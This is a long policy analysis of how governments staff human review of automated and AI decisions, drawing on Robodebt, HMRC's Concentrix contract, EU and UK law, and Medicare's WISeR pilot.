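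Britain has let organisations automate more decisions while keeping a right to human intervention. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law on 19 June 2025 (Fasken, 2025), and its rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now generally use software alone to make significant decisions, with tighter conditions if they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions, let them comment on and contest them, and provide human intervention on request.

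The reform therefore makes it easier to raise *N*, the number of decisions, but has no provision on the staff needed to review the extra challenges.

The safeguards apply only if nobody was meaningfully involved in the decision. The Department for Work and Pensions has said that a person will decide each case that begins with a bank check. If that person properly considers the evidence, the claimant will have the usual reconsideration and tribunal appeal but not the Act's right to human intervention. If understaffing leaves officials time only to confirm the bank's match, the claimant could argue that the Act's safeguards apply.

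The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, has been revising its guidance since the Act passed. Its existing guidance on AI advises that human reviewers need the authority and competence to overrule the software. It also recommends recording how often people ask for human intervention or contest a decision, and how often the organisation then changes the decision. An organisation that often changes decisions should consider correcting the system.

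Those records would give an agency its actual challenge rate and overturn rate, though not its error rate.

The regulator can order an organisation to comply and can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. It generally prefers to reprimand public bodies publicly, because a fine would take money from the services people use. If an agency is short of reviewers, an order to clear the queue by a set date would probably do more good than a fine or a reprimand.

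### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act contains more detailed duties than the GDPR, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide whether someone can receive or keep essential benefits, or must repay them. The high-risk category doesn't generally cover systems used for tax assessments or building permits.

The EU AI Act requires a company that builds a high-risk system to design it so that a person can understand, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. An organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls a deployer, must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

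A regulator could reasonably read "support" to include enough time, but the Act sets no ratio of overseers to decisions. Its closest rule applies when an AI system identifies someone remotely from a face or other physical feature. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If that rule covered the fictional agency's 10,000 weekly decisions and each check took ten minutes, the agency would need about 157 checkers. The rule shows that lawmakers can set a staffing requirement, although it applies before a decision and doesn't cover later challenges.

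Under the Act, a deployer must also suspend a system's use and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A year-long queue for people whose income has stopped might meet that test, but the agency would have to make that case against itself unless a limit had been set in advance.

Public bodies must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems. The assessment must cover how long and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect and how it could harm them. It must also describe the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. Public bodies then send the results to the national authority that supervises the market for AI systems.

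These assessments are close to a load forecast, because the frequency of use gives the authority roughly *N*. If the agency also had to estimate its challenge rate and the hours per review, the authority could work out whether the complaint arrangements were realistic. For the fictional agency, the authority could tell from three figures (10,000 decisions, a 4.35 per cent challenge rate and three hours per review) that 40 reviewers could not cope. The EU's AI Office has to produce a template for these assessments, so it could ask for the two missing estimates without waiting for a new law.

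Under the EU AI Act, someone affected by a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role in the decision, and can complain to the national authority. The Act doesn't create a right to have the decision reviewed. Any such right comes from the GDPR or national law.

A deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but each country decides to what extent public bodies can be fined. The Act doesn't list the impact assessment among the duties that carry this maximum, so any penalty for skipping it depends on national rules.

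None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Act as first passed also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. An agency that launches a benefits system in late 2026 can therefore reach full volume before the Act requires any assessment.

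### What a deadline can do

A legal deadline for reviews seems simpler than a staffing rule because it leaves the agency free to hire people, improve its decisions or issue fewer of them. The GDPR requires an organisation to tell a person within a month what it has done about a request under Article 22, and allows two more months if the complexity or number of requests makes this necessary.

However, an agency can have too few reviewers for weeks before it misses a deadline. With 40 reviewers and 435 challenges a week, the fictional agency would meet a one-month deadline for about the first 14 weeks after challenges reached that level, so a regulator who checked in week ten would find no breach. The 90-day limit on Medicare judges also did not prevent their backlog.

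An agency can also meet a deadline by reviewing less carefully. If its 40 reviewers cut the average review from three hours to 2.3, they could just keep pace with all 435 challenges. The quality of review would probably fall most in the slowest cases.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, comes closest to linking deadlines to capacity. In its guidelines on people's right to see their own data, the Board accepts that a temporary surge in requests, for instance after unusual publicity, can justify taking longer to respond. But it expects an organisation, especially one that handles a lot of data, to be able to meet the deadline in normal circumstances.

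For automated decisions, that would mean employing enough reviewers for the usual load and using the extra two months only for surges. If the fictional agency had 61 reviewers, the nearly 2,500 extra challenges prompted by the news report would lengthen its wait to about five weeks, slightly over the normal limit but well within the extended one. With 40 reviewers, it would miss the normal limit even without publicity. The guidelines are not binding, and the Board wrote them for requests to see data, which usually require less judgement than disputes about debts.

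## Why agencies went ahead without the capacity

Agencies can legally hire more reviewers than the rules require. Auditors and inquiries have documented several pressures that may explain why some hired too few, including savings promised in a budget and contractors working on commission. But inquiries investigate failures, so they would miss an agency that faced the same pressures and hired enough people. The public record is therefore better evidence that these pressures existed than that they caused the shortages.

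### Savings promised in advance

The Australian government announced Robodebt's savings before it had built the online system. In its May 2015 budget, it expected a package of welfare compliance measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by matching people's declared income against tax records. These figures come from the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The underlying proposal was for 866,857 reviews, which were expected to save A$1.1 billion gross, or about A$1,270 a review.

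Glenn had concluded that the department underestimated how many people would need help. The Royal Commission found that the department had also designed the system to make people respond online and to minimise their contact with officials, and that this was vital to the savings. Staff deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters, drawing on "behavioural insights" about how people would react.

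In the project's August 2015 risk management plan, which Glenn cites, officials noted that poor communication with outside groups could reduce the expected savings. They also listed a shortage of resources as a risk, but left out one likely cause, extra demand from people who struggled with the website.

It is less clear that anyone avoided hiring review officers to protect the savings, because the officers would have cost so little. Suppose an hour of staff time costs A$100. If 2 per cent of the 866,857 reviews led to an appeal, as in the pilot, and each appeal took five hours, the appeals would cost about A$8.7 million, less than 1 per cent of the expected savings. Having staff spend ten hours investigating every case would cost about A$867 million, or 79 per cent of the savings. The budget therefore explains the lack of investigators and phone staff much better than it explains any shortage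 of review officers.

Nor did the budget make hiring impossible, since the department took on 1,500 extra staff in 2017 and 2018, after the bad publicity.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the two departments involved document the basis for their assumptions when they develop compliance measures for the budget (recommendation 15.5). If those assumptions have to include how many people will need help, someone will at least have to choose a figure and justify it.

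### Forty-one days to approval

Officials sent the proposal to the social services minister, Scott Morrison, on 12 February 2015. Eight days later he authorised them to develop it, and on 25 March a cabinet committee approved it as one of 51 budget proposals from his portfolio. The final report on the pilot came five months later.

Ministers had made their priorities clear. Morrison had said in January that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the Royal Commission was struck by how far public servants would go to oblige ministers who wanted savings. But Macdonald (2023) reports in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, expressed reservations in 2014 about putting the policy forward without testing.

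In December 2015, seven months before the first online cases, the government extended the measure to two more years of income. When the full online system started in September 2016, the department had not properly evaluated the pilot or the manual stage, and it had left user testing of the screens until 2017. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name.

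Haste explains the missing tests well, although the timetable could move, as the department had already postponed the full launch from July to September. But ministers also received a misleading proposal, which haste does not explain. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, yet the proposal that reached the cabinet committee left averaging out and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. The Royal Commission thought that legislation to allow averaging would have met opposition in Parliament, which would presumably have slowed the scheme down.

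The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the department that ran Centrelink, had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers while they prepared the submission. It made the finding on the balance of probabilities and concluded that there was not enough admissible evidence to prove a criminal offence.

### What the department knew by January 2017

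By the end of 2016, critics were saying publicly that averaging was inaccurate and possibly unlawful. In January 2017 the department paused the online system to fix some of the problems, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. It also analysed its complaints that month and found that the first letter left people confused and unsure what to do next, and that many were calling the wrong unit.

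The department could still point to a small number of complaints, equal to less than 1 per cent of letters. But the number was low partly because of what the department counted as a complaint. On 4 January Ms C emailed the social services minister about a debt of A$4,386.09 for a period when she had been studying and working casually. She wrote that she had lost her job because of the stress and was having suicidal thoughts. Glenn found that the department had apparently not treated her email as a complaint. On 17 January it cut the debt to A$507.55.

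Even Glenn interpreted the low figure favourably, suggesting that the department might be resolving many problems by reassessing debts without recording a complaint. The pilot's final report had likewise listed a below-normal appeal rate among its results, although review officers had so far changed nearly every decision they reviewed.

There is moderate evidence that officials took silence as a sign of accuracy. British officials were similarly reassured by receiving only 20 complaints about the move to Universal Credit. It is not known whether the low number influenced a decision to expand in either case. The Australian department did act on the complaints it had recorded, and rewrote its letters within weeks.

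### A contractor paid by results

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, paid tax credits to about 4.4 million low-income families in 2015–16. In 2013 it estimated that it needed more than 1,000 extra staff to check enough claims for error and fraud. With public spending under pressure, it hired a company, Concentrix, instead. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into HMRC's contract with Concentrix* (2017), HMRC expected the company to investigate up to 1.5 million more awards a year and save £1.03 billion over the life of the contract.

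Concentrix earned a commission on the savings, at first 3.9 per cent and later 11 per cent, and was to receive nothing for a decision that a review overturned. HMRC wanted the company to bear the financial risk, but it had never used this kind of contract to check tax credits and had not tested it. In its 2013 pilot, HMRC had paid another company, Transactis, a fixed fee.

Under such a contract, a company is paid for the savings it finds, while answering calls adds to its expenses. HMRC recognised this risk and set service targets, but Concentrix met only 104 of 242 in its first eleven months. In July 2015 it answered 4.8 per cent of calls within five minutes, against a target of 90 per cent. HMRC eventually deducted £0.7 million for missed service targets, or 3 per cent of the commission it paid.

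The service broke down during the annual renewal of awards in 2016. The table compares Concentrix's plan with what happened.

| 2016 renewals | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations opened | 347,468 | 324,351 |
| Awards ended because the family did not renew | 21,839 | 45,508 |
| Calls received, 2 May to 5 September | 373,700 | 571,900 |
| Call centre staff at the peak | 189 | 146 |
| Requests for internal review | No forecast | 34,759 |
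| Investigations still open on 20 September | None | 181,000 |

Most of the awards in the second row ended in the second week of August. Concentrix had expected about 8,000 calls a week that month, but in the week of 15 August it received 48,000 and left 19,000 unanswered. A software update had also locked its staff out of claimants' records for 26 hours. At the start of August, Concentrix held 103,000 cases in which people had sent evidence as asked but staff had not dealt with it within 30 days. It told MPs that people who wrongly lost their payments went without them for six to eight weeks on average.

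HMRC stopped sending new cases on 7 September, two days after the problem reached a director general and about three weeks after calls peaked. It then diverted an average of 670 of its own staff for two months to finish the outstanding investigations.

By December, reviewers had overturned about 35,000 of the 42,000 decisions they had reconsidered. Those 35,000 were roughly a third of all Concentrix's decisions to stop or change an award, including those that nobody contested.

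Concentrix reviewed its own decisions and lost commission on each one it overturned. In July 2016 the Social Security Advisory Committee warned that this gave staff a reason to uphold its decisions, but the results give little support to that fear. About 5,500 of some 7,500 reviews of 2015 cases went in the claimant's favour, and Concentrix presumably handled most of those reviews before HMRC staff joined in. When HMRC and Concentrix ended the contract, however, HMRC agreed to let the company keep £6.9 million in payments for overturned decisions, which removed much of the penalty for getting them wrong.

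Working on commission clearly gave Concentrix a reason to spend less on staff, especially since it lost £20.5 million on the contract. HMRC's chief executive questioned whether payment by results suited this kind of service. A fixed fee might not have worked much better, though. In the pilot, the firm that handled calls answered only 68 per cent of them, and HMRC rated 70 per cent of Transactis's decisions as accurate. Medicare's recovery auditors also worked on commission, but they generated far fewer appeals after the government restricted what they could audit and set accuracy requirements. The other terms of a contract may therefore matter more than the method of payment.

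### Forecasts that ignored the previous year

Planners who have only seen manual cases may assume people will contest automated decisions at the same rate. This may have happened with Robodebt, where the 2 per cent appeal rate came from a pilot in which people explained their income to an officer by phone. It isn't publicly known whether the department used that rate to forecast appeals against the online system.

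Concentrix had better data but still underestimated how many families would lose their awards by not renewing. In the 2015 renewals, 19 per cent of the families it investigated lost them this way. It forecast 6 per cent for 2016, but the result was 14 per cent. It had assumed that its staff would close up to 30,000 cases a week and settle most before the deadline, but according to the National Audit Office they averaged 6,200 a week from May to July. Like the planners of Canada's Phoenix payroll system, Concentrix relied on productivity that its staff had not reached.

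Concentrix and HMRC also dropped a precaution they had taken in 2015, when Concentrix asked HMRC to spread out the terminations and HMRC ended the awards in batches over six weeks. In 2016 Concentrix did not ask, and HMRC ended the awards in about a week. HMRC later told MPs that the rise in calls had been entirely predictable. So a lack of recent data is a poor explanation for the Concentrix case.

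### Appeals that someone else pays for

An agency has less reason to plan for appeals if another body pays for them, which is why Britain expects departments to pay for the extra tribunal cases they predict. The Concentrix contract left HMRC responsible for tribunal appeals, but by December 2016 there had been only 795 of those, compared with 42,000 internal reviews. Even though the contract required Concentrix to carry out the internal reviews itself, it had not forecast them. In Robodebt, too, the department was responsible for the phone lines and internal reviews that came under strain.

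This is the weakest explanation. It may help account for slow tribunals, but the worst shortages in both programmes were in work that the agency or its contractor had to do itself.

### Staff cut before the system worked

In the clearest case of an agency cutting staff too early, Canada eliminated its pay advisers' jobs before Phoenix had processed any payments. HMRC similarly cut the number of people supervising Concentrix from 120 to 42 between August 2015 and September 2016. In October 2015 it withdrew 45 experts who had been helping Concentrix's staff learn its procedures. HMRC had scheduled that cut in its business case and went ahead with it, although Concentrix had just spent most of a year missing its targets.

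HMRC's general phone lines had the same problem on a larger scale. Its advisers spent 4.7 million hours on calls in 2022–23, 6 per cent less than three years earlier, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC* (2024). Callers and their agents spent 7 million hours waiting to speak to them, up from 3.2 million. The National Audit Office's *Taxpayers let down by poor HMRC customer service* reports that HMRC had hoped people would use its online services instead, but these reduced the pressure less than it expected. City AM's *Spending watchdog says HMRC in 'declining spiral'* puts the average wait at nearly 23 minutes in the eleven months to February 2024, up from five minutes five years earlier.

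Most of those calls probably had nothing to do with automated decisions, but the long waits were on lines HMRC ran itself, so commission cannot be the only reason for unanswered phones.

The explanation fits Robodebt less well, because the department added staff for the launch.

### The dispute over 20 per cent

Of the people Robodebt asked to explain a discrepancy, 20 per cent turned out to owe nothing. Critics treated this as an error rate, but Robodebt's managers reasonably replied that the share had been much the same under manual checks, at 17 per cent in 2007–08 and 25.5 per cent in 2009–10. Glenn agreed with the managers. Asking someone to explain a discrepancy is a fair way to protect public money, and the agency has not made a wrong decision if the explanation shows there is no debt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that an official had misled Glenn, but that finding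 concerned legal advice about averaging, so it does not undermine his view on this point.

But even if the percentage stays the same, the work grows with the number of cases. Twenty per cent of 20,000 manual investigations a year is 4,000 people, while 20 per cent of the 783,000 interventions planned for 2016–17 is 156,600. If each person contacted the department three times, the department would have to deal with about 470,000 contacts a year instead of 12,000, all from people who owed nothing.

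The share of cases ending without a debt should also have risen as the department moved on to less suspicious cases. The 2015 pilot provides some evidence for this, since about 30 per cent of all its cases ended without a debt, compared with 23 per cent in the higher-risk categories.

The share of people found to owe nothing may have stayed near 20 per cent partly because the software averaged the income of people who did not reply, whereas officers had once asked their employers for records. Suppose that 40 per cent of people reply, as in the pilot, and that 20 per cent of everyone contacted clears up the discrepancy. Then half of those who reply owe nothing. If the people who did not reply were just as likely to have a good explanation, the true share who owed nothing would be 50 per cent. It was probably lower, because people with a good explanation have more reason to reply. But the department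 could not use the 20 per cent figure to rule out a large number of wrong debts.

### The cost of not checking

The agencies' other defence is that delay does harm too. A veteran who receives a correct award two months sooner benefits from automation. Someone overpaid by £30 a week will owe £1,560 if the agency notices after a year and £9,360 if it notices after six.

HMRC's earlier record supports this argument. From 2009 it tried to catch more errors before paying tax credits, and it increased its checks from 123,000 in 2008–09 to nearly 2 million in 2010–11. Overpayments from error and fraud fell from 8.9 per cent of tax credits in 2008–09 to 4.7 per cent in 2013–14, before Concentrix started work, though other changes may have contributed. HMRC also increased its front-line checking staff from 1,100 to 1,500, so an agency under pressure to save money could still add people, though far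 more slowly than it added checks.

The argument is much weaker for Robodebt. Many of the people who received letters no longer claimed benefits, so any overpayment had stopped growing years before. Waiting a few months to hire staff and test the website would have delayed some repayments but would not have pushed those people further into debt.

HMRC paid Concentrix £32.5 million under a contract that produced estimated net savings of £193 million. It nevertheless concluded that the risks to customer service outweighed the benefits of using an outside company, so it brought the work back in-house and took on 243 Concentrix staff to help do it.

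## What this means for human oversight of AI at scale

Agencies and companies that use AI often promise to keep "a human in the loop", meaning that a person checks the system's output before it takes effect. What the promise is worth depends on how long that person has:

minutes per decision = checkers × productive minutes each ÷ decisions.

The fictional agency needs 78 checkers to spend ten minutes on each of its 10,000 weekly decisions. If it made 100,000 decisions a week with the same staff, they could spend only one minute on each. Keeping the ten-minute check would take about 780 checkers.

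A check also has to catch mistakes. Let *k* be the share of wrong decisions that a person checks, and *q* the share of those that the check catches. Then

errors that get through = wrong decisions × (1 − *k* × *q*).

The agency's 20 checkers in the earlier example could examine 2,550 decisions a week at ten minutes each, or all 10,000 at two and a half minutes each. If they use the slower check on randomly chosen decisions and catch 80 per cent of the mistakes in them, they will find 102 of the week's 500 wrong decisions. The quicker check will find more only if it catches more than about 20 per cent of mistakes. The agency can test this by slipping files with known errors into the checkers' work and counting how many they catch at each speed.

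### When a model replaces fixed rules

Anyone with Ms D's payslips could redo Robodebt's division and see where it went wrong. A machine-learning model combines many pieces of information in ways that nobody wrote down, so a decision can be wrong even when the facts in the file are correct and the result looks plausible. The reviewer has no faulty step to look for and must decide the case again from the evidence. If that raises the average review time from three hours to four, the fictional agency needs 82 reviewers instead of 61.

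Officials also find it harder to explain such a decision. Without clear reasons, some people will leave wrong decisions unchallenged and others will challenge right ones. Suppose the share of wrong decisions that people challenge (*w*) falls from 30 to 20 per cent, and the share of right decisions they challenge (*r*) rises from 3 to 5 per cent. The agency then receives 575 challenges a week instead of 435, yet unchallenged errors rise from 350 to 400.

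Software can also narrow what a reviewer sees. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes a tool that US disability examiners must use for initial decisions. It takes them through a fixed series of screens and produces the official explanation that judges later read. If the screens leave no room for a line of argument, the explanation won't contain it, and a judge has no sign that anything is missing.

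That tool follows fixed rules, which an agency can also change overnight. Talbert cites an estimate that releases fell by half after US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the "release" recommendation from software that assesses people for detention. An official who read that change could have predicted whom it would affect, but when a supplier retrains a model, officials may have to test it to learn whom the change affects.

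Suppose an update raises the fictional agency's error rate from 5 to 8 per cent. Challenges will eventually reach 516 a week, slightly more than 61 reviewers can decide. But only a fifth of challenges arrive in the first four weeks, so at first the agency receives about 16 more a week, within the normal weekly variation of 21. By the end of that month, the update has caused 1,200 extra wrong decisions, and managers are still relying on the old workload forecast.

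The agency can catch many bad updates before release by running each new version on a set of files that skilled staff have already rechecked. If the old version got 20 of 400 wrong and the new one gets 32 wrong, the agency should hold the update. This check takes very little staff time. The agency has to replace the files as its caseload changes and keep them from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the model to them. Its contract must also require the supplier to announce updates in advance. A version that passes can start with a tenth of the decisions and go through the same gates as a new launch.

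### What reviewers did when their workload doubled

Software companies have already run into this limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company whose technology chief told developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The technology chief measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the company accepts them. The paper covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

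Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The table scales the study's figures to 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | About 65 |
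| A person approved it without comment | 50 | About 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | About 99 |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of code that the company had AI tools review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

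Quality held up by the available measures. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The company accepted 85 per cent of pull requests at the end, down from 91 per cent before, which He and colleagues consider essentially flat. They see no sign of a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out slower damage, because these measures miss many defects and don't cover long-term maintenance. The acceptance rate is also weak evidence of quality when reviews have become lighter.

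A benefits agency should be careful about taking comfort from this. When a company releases faulty code, its customers often complain, and developers can undo the change for everyone at once. A person who is wrongly refused a benefit may never object, and reversing the refusal later doesn't make up for months without income. The number of changes that developers undo, like the number of complaints about Robodebt, leaves out the mistakes that nobody noticed.

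The reviewers' behaviour is more likely to carry over. Their employer had unusually generous AI budgets and good reason to want working software, yet reviewers approved most of the extra work without comment. A reviewer can read carefully and still leave no comment, so the study doesn't establish that they were rubber-stamping. But it shows that an organisation can double its output and meet its target while people look closely at a shrinking share of the work.

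### Choosing which decisions people check

An agency that can't check every decision has to choose which ones to check. A random sample finds errors that nobody contested, but it helps only the people in the sample. The fictional agency makes about 13,000 wrong decisions in half a year, and rechecking 400 decisions corrects about 20 errors.

To help the others, the agency has to find out what caused the 20 errors and search for similar cases. If 12 of the errors involve people with two employers, staff can review every decision about people with two employers. But a model's mistakes may have no common feature that officials can search for, and the agency may then have to redo a large batch of decisions.

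A sample can also miss errors that affect a small group. Suppose 1 per cent of applicants care for a relative and work irregular hours, and the model wrongly refuses half of them. A sample of 400 applicants would include about four from this group and two wrong refusals, too few to stand out. The agency can sample such groups more heavily, but only if it identifies them first.

Ranking decisions by risk prevents more errors with the same staff. A useful ranking puts first the decisions with the highest

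value of a check = chance of error × chance that a person catches it × harm ÷ minutes.

Computer scientists study a version of this problem called "learning to defer", in which software selects which cases to pass to people. When people have little time, the software should send them the cases where they are likely to do better than the software. These may differ from the cases where the software is least certain, because some of those are just as hard for people.

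If a good ranking puts 350 of the week's 500 wrong decisions among the 2,550 decisions that the 20 checkers can examine, they will catch 280, compared with 102 under random selection.

The other 150 are among the 7,450 decisions that nobody checks. A model can give a wrong decision a low risk score, and will tend to do so for everyone in the same situation, so the same kinds of people could miss out on checks every week. The agency would also learn nothing new about low-ranked decisions and couldn't tell whether an update had made them worse. It could use 200 of its 2,550 checks on a random sample of these decisions, which would take about 33 hours a week and find about three mistakes. If an update doubled the error rate among low-ranked decisions, the agency would probably notice within a month or two.

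### Using AI to check AI

An agency can also have a second AI system read each file and flag decisions that look wrong. Suppose every decision is a yes or no, and each system gets 95 per cent right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second will flag 475 of the 500 wrong decisions and 475 of the right ones. At ten minutes each, eight people could check all 950 flagged decisions, compared with the 78 needed to check every decision.

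If the two systems make exactly the same mistakes, the tool will flag none of the 500. Managers would see that the systems agree in every case and might well take that as proof of accuracy.

Real tools will fall between these extremes, and scientific peer review gives a rough idea of how similar AI reviewers can be. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports on a project in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for pairs of human reviewers and 5.1 per cent for pairs of one human and one AI.

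The figures suggest that a second AI reviewer adds less to the first than a person would. They don't prove that AI reviewers overlook the same problems, because they cover shared criticisms, many of which were presumably correct. The AI reviewers were often useful alongside people, and 81.8 per cent of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct.

Researchers and reviewers had similarly mixed views of the AI reviews tried out at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. In the survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9 per cent found the reviews useful, but 49.4 per cent thought they missed points a human would probably have caught. Survey opinions are weaker evidence than a count of missed errors, and a scientific paper is very different from a benefit claim.

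An agency can measure the overlap in its own systems by having skilled staff recheck a random sample of decisions without seeing either system's answer, then count how many of the wrong decisions the tool had flagged. This takes a larger sample than estimating the error rate. If staff find 20 wrong decisions and the tool had flagged 12 of them, the tool catches an estimated 60 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent.

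The reviewer's tool can also cause mistakes by leaving out evidence, as some of VA's automated summaries did. Reviewers who read only the summary to save time can't notice what it omits.

### WISeR

Medicare is now testing AI, human checks and payment by results together in the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, announced the model in July 2025. CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) describes a six-year programme of prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks whether Medicare will cover a treatment before giving it. WISeR began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

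Medicare's WISeR model covers more than a dozen treatments, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. About 207,500 people in the model's six states had at least one of these treatments in 2024, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *EXAMINING THE POTENTIAL IMPACT OF MEDICARE'S NEW WISER MODEL*. CMS had good reason to look at some of this spending. The average cost of a skin substitute service rose from about US$2,300 in 2019 to US$21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

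One technology company handles the requests in each state. A doctor can treat the patient without asking first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. Medicare's regional contractor pays or denies the claim based on the company's decision, according to the account of the rules in the Senate record, reproduced by congress.wiki (2026). Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) thought this effectively transferred decision-making authority to the companies. The GAO also found that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before launch.

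### Payment and safeguards

CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, much as it paid recovery auditors a share of what they recovered. It excludes emergency care and requires a licensed clinician to review every denial. CMS pays nothing for a denial that is overturned on appeal, and can take back money it has already paid. It also lowers payments to companies that score poorly on quality, which is measured by speed and accuracy. The reduction is only 5 to 10 per cent, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS.

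The strongest of these penalties depends on somebody appealing. Formal appeals are made against denied claims, so a doctor who cancels the treatment after a refusal has no claim to appeal. Hanson quotes the Government Accountability Office's finding that CMS calculates payment from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". If so, a company could earn its share from an abandoned request even if the refusal was wrong.

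Whether the clinicians' reviews protect patients depends on how much time they have. Records that EFF obtained show that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, denied more than it approved. Reviewing 20,000 denials in three months would take about 24 full-time clinicians at 20 minutes per denial, or six at five minutes. In both cases, a clinician would have reviewed every denial. To judge the safeguard, the public would need to know how many clinicians each company employed and how long they spent on each file.

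Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* say that clinicians with heavy workloads often defer to the AI. Early figures from Texas, however, suggest that reviewers there did more than confirm the first result. The company initially approved 62 per cent of requests, and 84 per cent after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis that reached the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) through EFF's lawsuit. If both percentages describe the same requests, reviewers approved 22 of every 38 not approved at first. Those 22 weren't necessarily AI errors, because the software may simply have passed every doubtful request to a clinician, as the rules intend.

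### Delays after the launch

CMS hoped that methods from private insurance would be faster and more accurate than its own. It gave the companies about six months to prepare and planned to have their online portals working by 5 January, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The companies were supposed to answer requests within three days. CMS wrote to four of the six companies about problems in the first three months. The table follows Hanson's account of the letters.

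| Company and state | Problem CMS raised | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter on 6 February, some for 23 days | Took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent, according to CMS's letter of 27 February | Blamed technical problems and a late start |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials | None in the released records |
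| Innovaccer, Ohio | Portal still not working after an extended deadline of 5 February | None in the released records |

CMS spotted these problems within weeks, partly because it had set a short deadline, and it threatened to withhold money from Innovaccer. *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes WISeR, reports that CMS ordered Virtix to submit a corrective plan for missing its deadlines about six months into the programme. Patients had already faced delays by then. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, treatments that had once taken about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval, and one request had gone unanswered for 83 days.

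About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. EFF reports that CMS kept the start date, so the company said it would approve every request until the software was ready. That was a sensible default, because the missing capacity would reduce Medicare's savings rather than deprive patients of treatment. But it evidently didn't work for everyone. One doctor's office in Ohio wrote in March that it had waited more than six weeks for the number that confirms a decision.

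CMS could turn the same idea into a rule for all six companies. If a request went unanswered for a set number of days, Medicare would treat it as approved and the company would earn nothing from it. This would give each company a strong reason to hire enough staff. Some doctors might flood a slow company with weak requests to get them approved automatically, so CMS would have to check a sample of these approvals.

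### Appeals and lost treatment

Contesting a refusal could take weeks, according to doctors interviewed in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (Fu, 2026). Thirty-one House Democrats asked CMS in a letter how many people had appealed and how often they had won, according to Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*. Even without those figures, another backlog like that of the 2010s seems unlikely at the present scale. Twenty thousand denials a quarter is 80,000 a year, and if one in ten led to an appeal, Medicare would receive another 8,000 first-level appeals a year, compared with 4.2 million in fiscal 2014. The other four companies would add to this. So far the strain has appeared before the appeals stage, in the companies' own queues and in doctors' offices.

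HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes how two researchers compared patients in the six states with those in the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, steroid injections in the six states fell by 15.0 per cent relative to other states, and the other listed treatments fell by 19.5 per cent. The researchers can't yet tell whether the lost treatment was wasteful or necessary.

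Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports that the decline in injections shrank from roughly 21 per cent in the first quarter to 9 per cent in the second, which would make sense if delays at the launch had caused much of the decline. The decline in the other treatments barely changed, from 21 to 18 per cent. CMS could learn more by having independent clinicians recheck a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed.

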